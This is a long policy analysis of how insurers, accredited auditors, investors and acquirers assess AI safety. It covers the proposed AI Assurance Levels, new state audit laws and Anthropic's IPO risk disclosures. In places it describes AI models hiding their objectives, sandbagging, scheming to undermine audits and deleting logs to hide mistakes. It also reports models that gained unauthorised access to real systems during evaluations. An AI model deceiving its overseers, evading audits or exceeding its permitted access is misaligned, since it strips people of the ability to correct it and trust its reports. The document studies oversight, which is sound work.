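A fund without some expertise might compare consultancies only on price, because it might not know to ask how many situations each planned to test or whether the agent was likely to recognise them as tests. Experience would correct some mistakes. A fund that overpaid for a poor fraud detector would soon notice its losses, but it might own a deceptive agent for years without finding out. Even the expensive evaluation could miss the deception if the agent recognised the test. Buyers are therefore likely to find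 the quality of alignment evaluations harder to judge than that of most other technical checks.

The difference in price may shrink. According to Trout, cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. Alignment evaluations have also been partly automated, as in Souly and colleagues' study. If a consultancy could cheaply adapt such tools to an agent that pays invoices, the fund would not have to choose between a week of reading and two months of experiments.

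Who chooses the examiner also affects whether the cheap evaluation wins. A company buying insurance chooses its own examiner and often wants a lenient one, whereas an acquirer chooses someone to examine another company and will inherit any faults the examiner misses. We can therefore infer little about acquisitions from the evidence about brokers, although acquirers in a hurry to close a deal may still accept a superficial check.

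Even some insurance clients should prefer a strict examiner. Woods and Moore point out that an insurer with high standards attracts safer clients, pays fewer claims and should be able to charge less. Brokers know which insurers are strict, but they earn no extra commission for the time it takes to explain the advantages to clients.

There is less evidence that people will mistake a shallow assessment for proof of safety. The parties to a deal usually keep their reports private, so few outsiders could be misled by them. A certificate is riskier because a company can show it to anyone. Merchants that handle credit cards must confirm every year that they meet the card industry's security standard. Yet Woods and Moore note that after nearly all the best-known thefts of card data, investigators found that the company had not been following the standard.

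A certificate can also have legal value. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a 2026 Connecticut law that lets the state approve up to five private organisations to certify AI systems. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court, though it would not give the company complete protection. Lenient certifiers could therefore give an unsafe company a better legal defence without making its product any safer.

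Dilution also requires a better evaluation that paid assessment could displace. Nobody was going to spend two months testing a small company like Tallow Street for deception, so a modest check would probably be an improvement if the company did not exaggerate what the check covered. The sceptics have a stronger case at the leading developers, whose models government institutes already test. A developer that could satisfy its investors and insurers with an easier assessment would have less reason to give those institutes time and access.

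### Whether insurers' losses keep them honest

The usual reply is that an insurer that covers a dangerous system may have to pay for the damage, while a certifier that approves it still collects its fee. AI Frontiers argues that certifiers will tend to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, and proposes mandatory insurance to correct the incentive.

An insurer can make money without knowing which of its clients are safe. Suppose it covers 100 AI companies, each of which might cause one $1 million loss a year. Half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance of a loss, and half are careless, with a 5 per cent chance. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges each one $40,000 a year. It collects $4 million and expects to pay out $3 million, for an expected profit of $1 million. A careless company that became careful would save the insurer $40,000 a year in expected claims, but its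 premium would not change.

Competition could improve matters. A rival that could identify the careful companies could offer them cover for $30,000 and take them all. The first insurer would be left with the careless half, at an expected cost of $50,000 each, and would start to lose money. But the rival expects $10,000 in claims from each careful company, so it can afford to spend less than $20,000 a year on examining it. That might pay for an automated scan but not for two months of alignment testing, however much the tests might protect people outside the contract.

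Something like this competition happened in cyber insurance. Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* describes two decades in which clients and brokers looked for the lowest prices and standards, so insurers with real expertise had little chance to use it. Ransomware losses ended that period and made room for insurers that could price the risk accurately and push clients towards better security. Trout adds that insurers now broadly agree on requiring some protections, including a second proof of identity at login. Wolff has since given a milder account of the market in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). It says that more data has helped insurers give better security advice, and that regulation became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline. The bleakest account of cyber insurance therefore fits the years before 2020 better than the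 years since.

That change came only after a wave of expensive claims. AI agents that pay the wrong accounts could produce a similar wave, which would give insurers good reason to test for hidden instructions. But a model that conceals its aims might produce no claims until it caused a disaster. Meanwhile, insurers can protect themselves without understanding the technology. CSIS observes that many are excluding AI losses instead of setting standards. Others use trends in lawsuits to set prices, and Szpruch doubts that this will encourage anyone to build safer systems.

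Insurers as a group also do not necessarily want a much safer world. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that each insurer gains in the short term when its own clients have fewer accidents, but that the industry as a whole depends on risk. If AI became very safe, companies would have little reason to insure it. This objection is weaker than the others, because an insurer facing a large claim next year is unlikely to put its industry's long-term interests first.

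In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham (2025) reject pessimism about the market and predict that insurers will meet the demand for AI cover, as they have for earlier kinds of liability. Abraham is also one of the scholars who questioned the regulation thesis, but the two positions are compatible because insurers could meet that demand without making AI any safer.

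Sceptics mostly want someone other than the buyer to decide how thorough an assessment must be. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests, though they expect regulators to struggle with many of the technical questions that insurers face. Woods and Moore suggest minimum standards for insurers' risk assessments, so that strict insurers would not lose clients to lax ones. The payment card industry agreed on a common standard by itself, but insurers that did the same would probably break competition law.

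## The case for accredited safety audits that the market then relies on

Brundage and colleagues propose that accredited auditors examine "frontier" AI developers, those whose general-purpose systems perform no more than a year behind the best in existence. A common standard would set how thorough each assessment should be, rather than each buyer deciding, and investors, insurers and customers would use the auditors' conclusions. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including misaligned aims), theft of models or data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

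Investors and insurers can afford a deeper examination if they share one audit. Suppose fifty of them want to know whether the same model is honest, and each has $20,000 to spend. Each could buy about a week of reading and interviews on its own, and the developer would have to answer fifty sets of questions. If they pooled their money, they would have $1 million, which might pay for several months of testing with inside access to the company. In practice the developer would probably pay for the audit, although Brundage and colleagues want urgent research into alternatives.

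Miles Brundage, once head of policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes these audits. He told Fortune (2026) that it is a think tank and is not trying to sign up large companies as customers. AVERI's funders include AIUC, the insurance startup. The paper's many authors include Trout and Dattani of AIUC, as well as staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more testing work if audits became routine.

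### The four AI Assurance Levels

Sceptics fear that a shallow check will be mistaken for a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), one of four grades of confidence that an audit can give.

At AAL-1, an auditor examines one AI system. The auditor can send questions to several versions of it, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The developer also supplies some internal documents and lets the auditor interview a few key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and safeguards that plainly fail. But the auditor takes most of the developer's statements at face value, and would probably miss a second, riskier system that the developer did not mention. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system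 can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The developer gives partial access to the internals of its most important models, along with samples of its training and testing logs, records of its computing use, and its safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe). The auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, looks for sandbagging, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. The auditor also interviews staff in several departments to help establish whether they follow the written policies. An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results,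 but its conclusions depend on the sampled areas being typical and the company not trying to deceive anyone.

AAL-3 requires little of that trust. Auditors stay for years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. They monitor the company continuously, and a full account of its computing power should expose any large hidden training run. These measures would uncover most concealment. The findings still depend on working monitoring equipment and at least one honest, competent auditor. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

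AAL-4 is for cases where a developer might cheat with great skill and resources. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident records and take apart samples of the hardware. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, an entirely new method of evasion could succeed.

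| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible (as of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

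The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed heavy investment in new methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than the developer's own account. They want AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art, whose newest systems are the least understood. A company could count as one of these if, within the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

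The assurance levels mainly grade how far an auditor can rule out error and deception by the company. Even full access to a model does not help much in detecting deception by the model itself if nobody knows how to find a hidden aim inside it. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-3 audit could still miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. In January 2026 they thought AI systems were at least a few months away from scheming in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and said that auditors would eventually need methods to rule this out. An investor should therefore not read "high assurance" on a report as high confidence that the model is aligned.

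### Auditing the whole company

An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that built it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer may have a well-behaved public chatbot and a more powerful internal model with few restrictions. It may guard its public service carefully but store the model itself on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal it and run it without any safeguards. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination, as when a model that behaves well in conversation gains control of other software.

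The auditors would examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Staff interviews might reveal, for instance, that managers press the safety team to approve releases early, which a test of the model alone would not show.

Each certificate would also specify the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If the developer changed one of these materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors might revisit a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. No consensus exists on how large a change must be to require a new review. The threshold needs to be high enough that certificates don't lapse constantly,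 but low enough that buyers don't rely on outdated findings.

### Who audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus endorsements in specialities such as alignment and biosecurity. Firms could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, who would take responsibility for the whole audit.

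A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would oversee the auditors. The United States created the PCAOB after the Enron accounting scandal to set standards for the firms that audit listed companies and inspect their work. The AI body would be a private nonprofit, so that it could pay higher salaries than a government agency, but a government would approve its standards. To check an audit, it could give a second team the same access as the first and see whether both reached the same conclusions. An auditor who did poor work could face a fine or lose accreditation. To make the body harder to capture, several governments might appoint its board, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

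Financial auditing is an imperfect model. Brundage and colleagues concede that conflicts of interest have persisted since the post-Enron reforms, and that auditors can follow every procedure and still miss a serious problem. The public also tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, which auditors have never promised. An AI audit could easily create the same misunderstanding.

### Using an audit in a deal or a policy

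Tallow Street rents the language model behind its agent from a large developer. If the developer had passed an AAL-2 audit, the fund's consultants would read the public summary and check that the certificate is still valid, that the audit covered unintended behaviour, and that Tallow Street uses the audited version of the model with the same safeguards.

They could then spend their four weeks on what the developer's auditor never saw, such as the agent's power to pay $5,000 without approval, the deletion of its logs and the fraud-detection model. The fund might also ask for a representation that Tallow Street uses only audited versions, and a promise to report any lapse in the certificate. An insurer could offer a lower premium on the same conditions. Brundage and colleagues cite a proposed underwriting standard from AIUC as an example of how insurers could treat audited and unaudited models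 differently.

If nobody has audited the language model, the consultants can still test Tallow Street's agent. They might build dozens of situations in which it could gain by hiding a mistake, and find that it always reports the truth. But they would have only the same access to the model as any other customer, so they would not know whether the developer had trained it on similar tests, whether thieves could tamper with it, or whether the developer planned to replace it the following week. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if the model has also been audited. They still want separate checks of how each product uses the model, especially in high-risk settings.

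Insurers fear that one fault in a popular model will produce thousands of claims at once. A shared audit could help, because it examines the model that all those clients use. But if every insurer relied on the same audit, one mistake by the auditor would affect them all. Fifty separate checks might be shallow, but they would not all miss the same faults. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors partly to avoid such shared mistakes.

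They are also more cautious than Trout about what insurance can do. They think it is most likely to reduce everyday risks from using AI, and less likely to help with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, where Trout expects it to help most. Trout is one of the paper's authors, but authors did not have to agree with every claim.

### Cost, expertise and checklists

The fees look affordable for developers. A $600,000 audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.12 per cent of that revenue. The staff time and the risk that an auditor leaks valuable secrets may be a greater burden. To limit leaks, Brundage and colleagues would borrow methods from acquisitions, where advisers often read sensitive files under strict controls, and would have auditors do some work on the developer's premises.

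Even a modestly priced audit can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals refuse to pay for one. Customers and insurers also will not push every developer to get audited, because some, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise selling a product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits when buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and see a case for requiring them by law more generally.

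Finding enough qualified auditors would be hard. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the developers, and lead auditors could not hold a direct stake in a company they examine. Auditors would also have few clients, so each client could provide a large share of their fees. Some rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor with six frontier clients paying equal fees, and no other business, would get about 17 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI, which would weaken one of the main protections for auditors' independence.

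Some advocates of accredited audits would increase the supply of auditors by training academic researchers and pairing large accounting or law firms with specialist testers. They would also protect auditors who follow good practice from some lawsuits, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. These measures would take time, and the advocates warn that demanding more audits than the profession can do well encourages auditors to cut corners.

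A formal regime could also become the box-ticking exercise it was supposed to replace, with developers learning to pass the test without becoming safer. Official standards can take years to revise, while AI changes in months. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* adds that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains very difficult.

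Brundage and colleagues reply that the standards should set the goals of an audit and let the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests and keep the questions secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. This seems a good answer to predictable tests, but it gives auditors a lot of discretion, which a lenient auditor could use to please a client. The proposal therefore depends heavily on an oversight body that can recognise poor work.

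Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws mostly require developers to have safety policies but set few requirements for what those policies must achieve. A company could therefore get a clean report by following a weak policy.

### Laws and pledges by late 2026

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer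 must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which investors and insurers could read without commissioning their own audit.

The Illinois audit is narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditor checks compliance with the act, mainly whether the developer follows the safety framework it wrote. In that framework, the developer must explain how it handles catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight. But the act sets no standard for the model's behaviour and does not expressly require the auditor to test the model. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise but needs no accreditation. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the maximum first penalty is about what an AAL-2 audit costs.

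The act also lets a developer comply by following federal rules, but only if those rules require audits at least as strict as the state's.

Laws elsewhere rely more on developers' own reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audit with laws in California and New York and parts of the European Union's AI Act, which generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, supports California's approach as a way to gather evidence about AI risks, but says the state must strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

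California has started by regulating auditors, without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" and sets requirements for their expertise, according to the California State Senate. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Illinois requires audits but does not accredit the auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

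SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise just by signing a contract, and an investor would learn little from that alone.

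Some developers support compulsory audits. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and CBS News reported that the company has since backed another proposal for mandatory independent audits. This fits the argument that careful companies want their rivals to bear the same costs, but a developer might also support audits because it expects to pass them easily.

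California's legislators are now considering a stricter bill, the Assure Act. It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for continuous monitoring, modelled on the inspectors who work inside America's largest banks and its nuclear power plants.

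## What investors and their consultants check

The accredited audits that Brundage and colleagues propose do not exist yet, so investors still decide for themselves what to examine. Several consultancies advertise their checks, and some investors have published the questions they ask. Both groups cover matters that affect safety, such as whether an outsider could hijack an agent, but almost nobody offers to check whether an AI system would deceive its users. The advertisements show what consultants sell but not how well they do the work, and clients can pay for checks that aren't advertised.

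### What consultants offer

PwC's *AI and technology due diligence* lists six kinds of review. Most assess whether the target company can deliver, including how mature its AI is, whether its software can scale and whether its planned products will arrive on time. The review of data and compliance covers data quality, privacy and "alignment with responsible AI principles". Here, alignment means that a company's practices match a set of principles, which consultants could confirm without testing how the model behaves when lying would benefit it.

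AKF Partners' *Technical Due Diligence for AI Deals in 2026* recommends requesting each model's precision and recall over the past six to twelve months. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it catches. Tallow Street's fraud model, for example, caught 84 per cent of the fake invoices, so its recall was 84 per cent. A decline in either measure may mean that conditions have changed since the company trained the model. AKF also examines running costs, security, and whether competitors could easily copy the technology. A simple review takes one day with the managers and three to five days of analysis, and a complex one takes two to three weeks. This is long enough to spot a decline in the company's records but leaves little time to design new experiments.

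BSI, Britain's national standards body, tests AI models and issues a "confirmation letter" with the results. *AI Performance* (2025), a BSI brochure, markets the letter to investors as evidence of performance, robustness and fairness. In the same brochure, BSI promises startups that the letter will assure customers of their product's "trustworthiness", which is a much broader claim. Sceptics of paid assessment worry about specific test results being presented as a general assurance in this way.

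### Tests for "hidden misalignment"

NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, comes closest to advertising an alignment evaluation. It offers to "measure, analyze and remediate the risk of hidden misalignment", and says it has tested AI components during mergers and acquisitions for more than ten years. Much of that experience predates agents like Tallow Street's, so it is weak evidence that NCC Group can test them well for deception.

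NCC Group sells this work as a "Bias and Toxicity Assessment", which aims to make people less likely to use a model against its intended purpose. The name and aim suggest that the testers look for prejudiced or abusive output and for ways to misuse the model, but the company does not describe the tests. Its brochure, *AI Security Testing Services*, is mostly about security and adds only a "content-driven evaluation" of whether a system is aligned with its intended objective. A newer web page, *Build AI Cyber Resilience*, repeats the wording about hidden misalignment and does not describe a method either.

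Tests of whether a model will misbehave when given the chance are still "nascent", according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. Reading a sample of ordinary output might show that Tallow Street's agent writes ruder emails to foreign suppliers, but not whether it would alter its log to hide a mistaken payment.

The brochure also mentions a method called Models-As-Threat-Actors, which treats the model as a possible attacker. This could make a system safer without detecting misalignment. Consultants who assumed that Tallow Street's agent was hostile would notice that it can edit its own log, and would probably recommend keeping a copy where the agent cannot reach it.

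### The questions investors ask

Some investors work from their own list of questions. UT Ventures starts with a fifteen-minute call, in which the investor asks for a live demonstration on new inputs, the profit margin on AI sales and the names of the three biggest customers. Companies that pass then get about eighty questions. Many are meant to catch founders who exaggerate, for instance by passing off human work as automation. Others cover licences for training data, theft of models and attacks on agents.

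The UT Ventures question closest to alignment is about how an agent responds to a request that is ambiguous or outside its job, and whether it fails safely, asks for help or acts unpredictably. The answer could reveal poor judgement by the agent. The list has no question about whether the agent might conceal something or pursue its own aims, although its questions about founders are carefully designed to detect this behaviour.

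*Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, describes a framework from Radical Ventures, a fund that invests only in AI. The fund adapted it from its own due diligence and published it for other investors. The framework is a risk register in which an investor lists possible harms and scores each by likelihood and severity. It covers social and ethical impact, legal compliance and technical risk, and suggests ways to reduce the risks. An investor could add misalignment to the register but would have little basis for scoring it. For example, someone who had never heard of an agent hiding a mistake would probably rate that as unlikely. However, Morris and Rosenberg intend the scores to guide a discussion rather than settle it.

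In December 2025 two investor networks, Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, released a toolkit with the Project Liberty Institute, which promotes people's control over their data. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), the toolkit's main themes are data, governance, trust and dependence on suppliers. An investor concerned about dependence on suppliers might ask whether Tallow Street could replace the language model it rents. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) advertises an accompanying introduction to AI as having "no superintelligence talk". Leaving out superintelligence is reasonable for an audience that mostly backs small software companies, but it suggests that the project was aimed at everyday risks.

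| Kind of check | Typical items | Who lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Accuracy, decline over time, cost of growth | PwC, AKF Partners, BSI, UT Ventures |
| Data rights | Origin of training data, licences, consent, privacy | PwC, AKF Partners, UT Ventures, Project Liberty Institute |
| Security | Prompt injection, corrupted training data, stolen models | AKF Partners, NCC Group, UT Ventures |
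| Compliance | AI laws, privacy laws, rules for particular industries | PwC, AKF Partners, NCC Group, UT Ventures, Morris and Rosenberg |
| Misuse | Inputs that draw out dangerous or abusive output | NCC Group, UT Ventures |
| Alignment | "Hidden misalignment", with no method given | NCC Group |

The items most providers list are those likely to cost an investor money within a few years. A fund that buys a company with unlicensed training data may soon face a lawsuit, but it may resell a company before anyone notices that the company's AI agent is deceptive.

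### A survey of venture investors

The organisations behind the toolkit also surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026, and interviewed 30 people, some from institutions that invest in venture funds. Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents expect companies with stronger "responsible data and AI practices" to do better financially, as do 83 per cent of those with more than five years of experience. Tomei and colleagues' case for markets depends on investors believing something like this.

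Far fewer respondents thought they could act on the belief. In ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, the survey's lead researcher, Oliver Nixon, reports that 14 per cent rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as good. Only 27 per cent thought they had enough expertise, compared with 74 per cent who felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026).

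These percentages come from only 56 respondents. About 41 linked responsible AI to financial success, about 15 thought they had enough expertise and about 8 rated their risk assessment as good. Even if the sample was random, the true share who make the link to financial success could easily be 12 points above or below the reported 73 per cent.

The sample was also not random, because Reframe Venture and ImpactVC sent the survey to their own communities of investors already interested in responsible or socially useful investment. In early December, when 50 people had replied, Reframe Venture asked its newsletter's readers to help it reach 100, but the final total was 56. People who answer such an appeal are probably keener on responsible AI than most venture investors, so 73 per cent is likely too high for the profession as a whole.

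The 14 per cent is harder to interpret. If enthusiasts do not trust their own assessments, other investors may be even less prepared, but enthusiasts may also judge themselves more strictly. The sponsors also have an interest in the result. Reframe Venture offers both the toolkit and training in responsible AI, so it benefits from a finding that investors value the subject but lack the skills.

"Responsible AI" is also much broader than alignment. An investor could agree that it helps a company sell while thinking only of privacy and transparency, and never consider whether a model might sabotage its user's work. However, 84 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could disempower the people who use it.

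The pension funds and other institutions that supply the money may press for improvement. ImpactAlpha reports that American institutions have begun asking venture funds how they manage AI risk, and about half of the surveyed investors expected the subject to come up when they next raised money. But the institutions may struggle to judge the answers. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* describes an earlier survey in which only 19 per cent of them thought they had enough in-house expertise.

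### Relying on other investors

An investor with plenty of expertise may still choose not to use it. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) examines how venture funds behave, starting from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had raised more than $2 billion from investors including Sequoia Capital, SoftBank and BlackRock. Yet it lacked proper accounts and adequate protection for customers' money, and had close ties to a trading firm that its founder had also started.

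Aran and Packin describe what they call "proxy due diligence", in which an investor infers that a company is trustworthy because other reputable investors have backed it. Those investors may have reasoned the same way. If three well-known funds each invested in Tallow Street because of the other two, its list of shareholders would look impressive even though nobody had tested the agent. Investors who share an accredited audit also rely on someone else's work, but they know that someone did the work and how thorough it was.

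Aran and Packin cite a survey of nearly 900 venture investors, who on average spent 118 hours on each investment and called ten references. But standards tend to fall in a boom. The hedge fund Tiger Global sometimes completed its due diligence in days, and the share of venture deals in which investors required a formal legal opinion fell from about three-quarters to about half in three years. Founders with several offers prefer investors who decide quickly, so a fund known to be slow may lose access to the best companies. AKF Partners reports that timetables for AI deals have likewise shrunk from months to weeks.

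This haste can be rational because a few investments produce most of a venture fund's profits. Aran and Packin cite figures in which about 6 per cent of investments account for 60 per cent or more of returns. Missing one of those investments can cost a fund more than backing several companies that fail.

Suppose a fund can buy a stake for $10 million, with an expected profit of $15 million after allowing for a 10 per cent chance that a hidden fault makes the stake worthless. A four-week check would find the fault, and avoiding a $10 million loss one time in ten would raise the expected profit to $16 million. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that a faster rival takes the deal during those four weeks, the expected profit falls to $14.4 million, so the fund does better without the check, even if the check is free. A fund that holds thirty such stakes can also survive the occasional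 failure.

The fund cannot lose more than its $10 million, however much damage the fault does to other people. Aran and Packin point out that employees and customers often assume a famous investor has examined a company thoroughly, and can be harmed when it hasn't. They have little legal protection. Fund managers owe a duty of care to their own backers, but their contracts with those backers often limit it, and managers rarely promise particular checks.

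Aran and Packin would like the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to publish non-binding guidance and the industry to adopt a voluntary code. They also hope software will speed up checks. In the example, a check that took one day would hardly delay the deal, so the fund would have good reason to run it. A code could also help if most funds followed it, because founders could no longer avoid questions by choosing a different investor. But none of this would make anyone test for deception unless the guidance or the code specifically called for it.

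### Investors in the leading developers

No investor in a leading developer appears to have published a safety check it made before investing. Some may have made checks privately, but outsiders cannot tell how many did or what they found.

Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) examined two startup accelerators and the ten largest venture funds with investments in generative AI. Only one of the twelve said it carried out human rights due diligence, and three mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology. Amnesty wrote to all twelve, and none replied. The study relied on public documents, so some firms may have done more than they revealed, and their practices may have changed since 2023. Five of the twelve also appear in Aran and Packin's list of investors in FTX.

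### What a public offering adds

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose far more than one that raises money privately. In the United States it files a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement gets something important wrong or leaves out something important that it should have included, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake.

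The banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can prove that they made a reasonable investigation and had good reason to believe what the document said. "Reasonable" means what a prudent person would do when managing their own property. This rule does not require banks to investigate, but a bank that didn't would have no defence in court. Banks therefore have a legal reason to be thorough that most private investors lack.

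The banks check whether the prospectus is accurate, but an accurate prospectus can describe a dangerous product. If a developer warns that its models sometimes hide their aims, the banks can ask for the evidence and look for anything worse the company left out. They would probably not have to run their own alignment tests. The SEC also reviews the filing, but it does not judge whether the product is safe or the shares are a good investment.

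Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to the SEC, and the public version followed on 26 October. By late November the company was publicly traded and worth about $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, which Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares with 15,600 words in Meta's filing.

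Anthropic warns in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also picks out several passages about alignment. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. The models also do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. These passages should worry an investor who plans to rely on Anthropic's own tests.

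The filing also describes actual incidents. Mills recounts that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to gain an administrator's powers, then collected more login details, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic reported no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. A bank could investigate that conclusion by reading the records and interviewing the staff involved, but could do little to verify a general warning about extinction.

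The State of AI, a news site, argues that such warnings carry more weight in a prospectus than in an essay or interview, because the company makes them under legal liability. But liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since investors will find it harder to complain about a loss the prospectus warned of. So the length of the list is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are.

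Critics think the filing is still too mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and plays down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

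Shareholders alarmed by the disclosures have few ways to respond. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special share, so other investors cannot count on outvoting them. Those investors can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but the company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed. The leverage that Tomei and colleagues expect investors to have may be weak at such a company.

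Independent audits could make such filings more useful. Under the 1933 act, banks can generally rely on a section that a named expert has certified, such as the audited accounts, unless they have reason to doubt it. The expert is then liable for that section. If a developer included a safety audit on those terms, investors would have a specialist's opinion and could sue the specialist for careless work. Auditors might accept that liability for a review of security controls, but certifying that a model has no hidden aims would be much riskier for them.

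## What acquirers check and write into contracts

An acquirer has more reason than a minority investor to look for faults, and it can refuse to buy until it has seen the evidence. Lawyers' checklists for acquirers come closer to covering alignment than most consultants' advertisements do. Tobey and colleagues warn that AI systems sometimes act differently in use than in tests. If the target company's AI controls machinery or makes decisions that seriously affect people, they suggest asking whether the company has studied worst-case failures. *AI deals no illusions*, a guide for buyers from the law firm Reed Smith, adds safety cases, fail-safes and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to the list of things to check for high-stakes products.

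*Addressing AI Risks in Merger and Acquisition Transactions* (Florman and Dubyak, 2026) also calls for a full list of the AI systems the target uses, because staff often adopt tools without formal approval. If Tallow Street had never tested its agent for dishonesty, a review of its records would reveal that the tests were missing, but not whether the agent is dishonest. The fund would have to run its own tests, or write a contract that protects it if the agent turns out to be dishonest.

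### From a finding to a contract term

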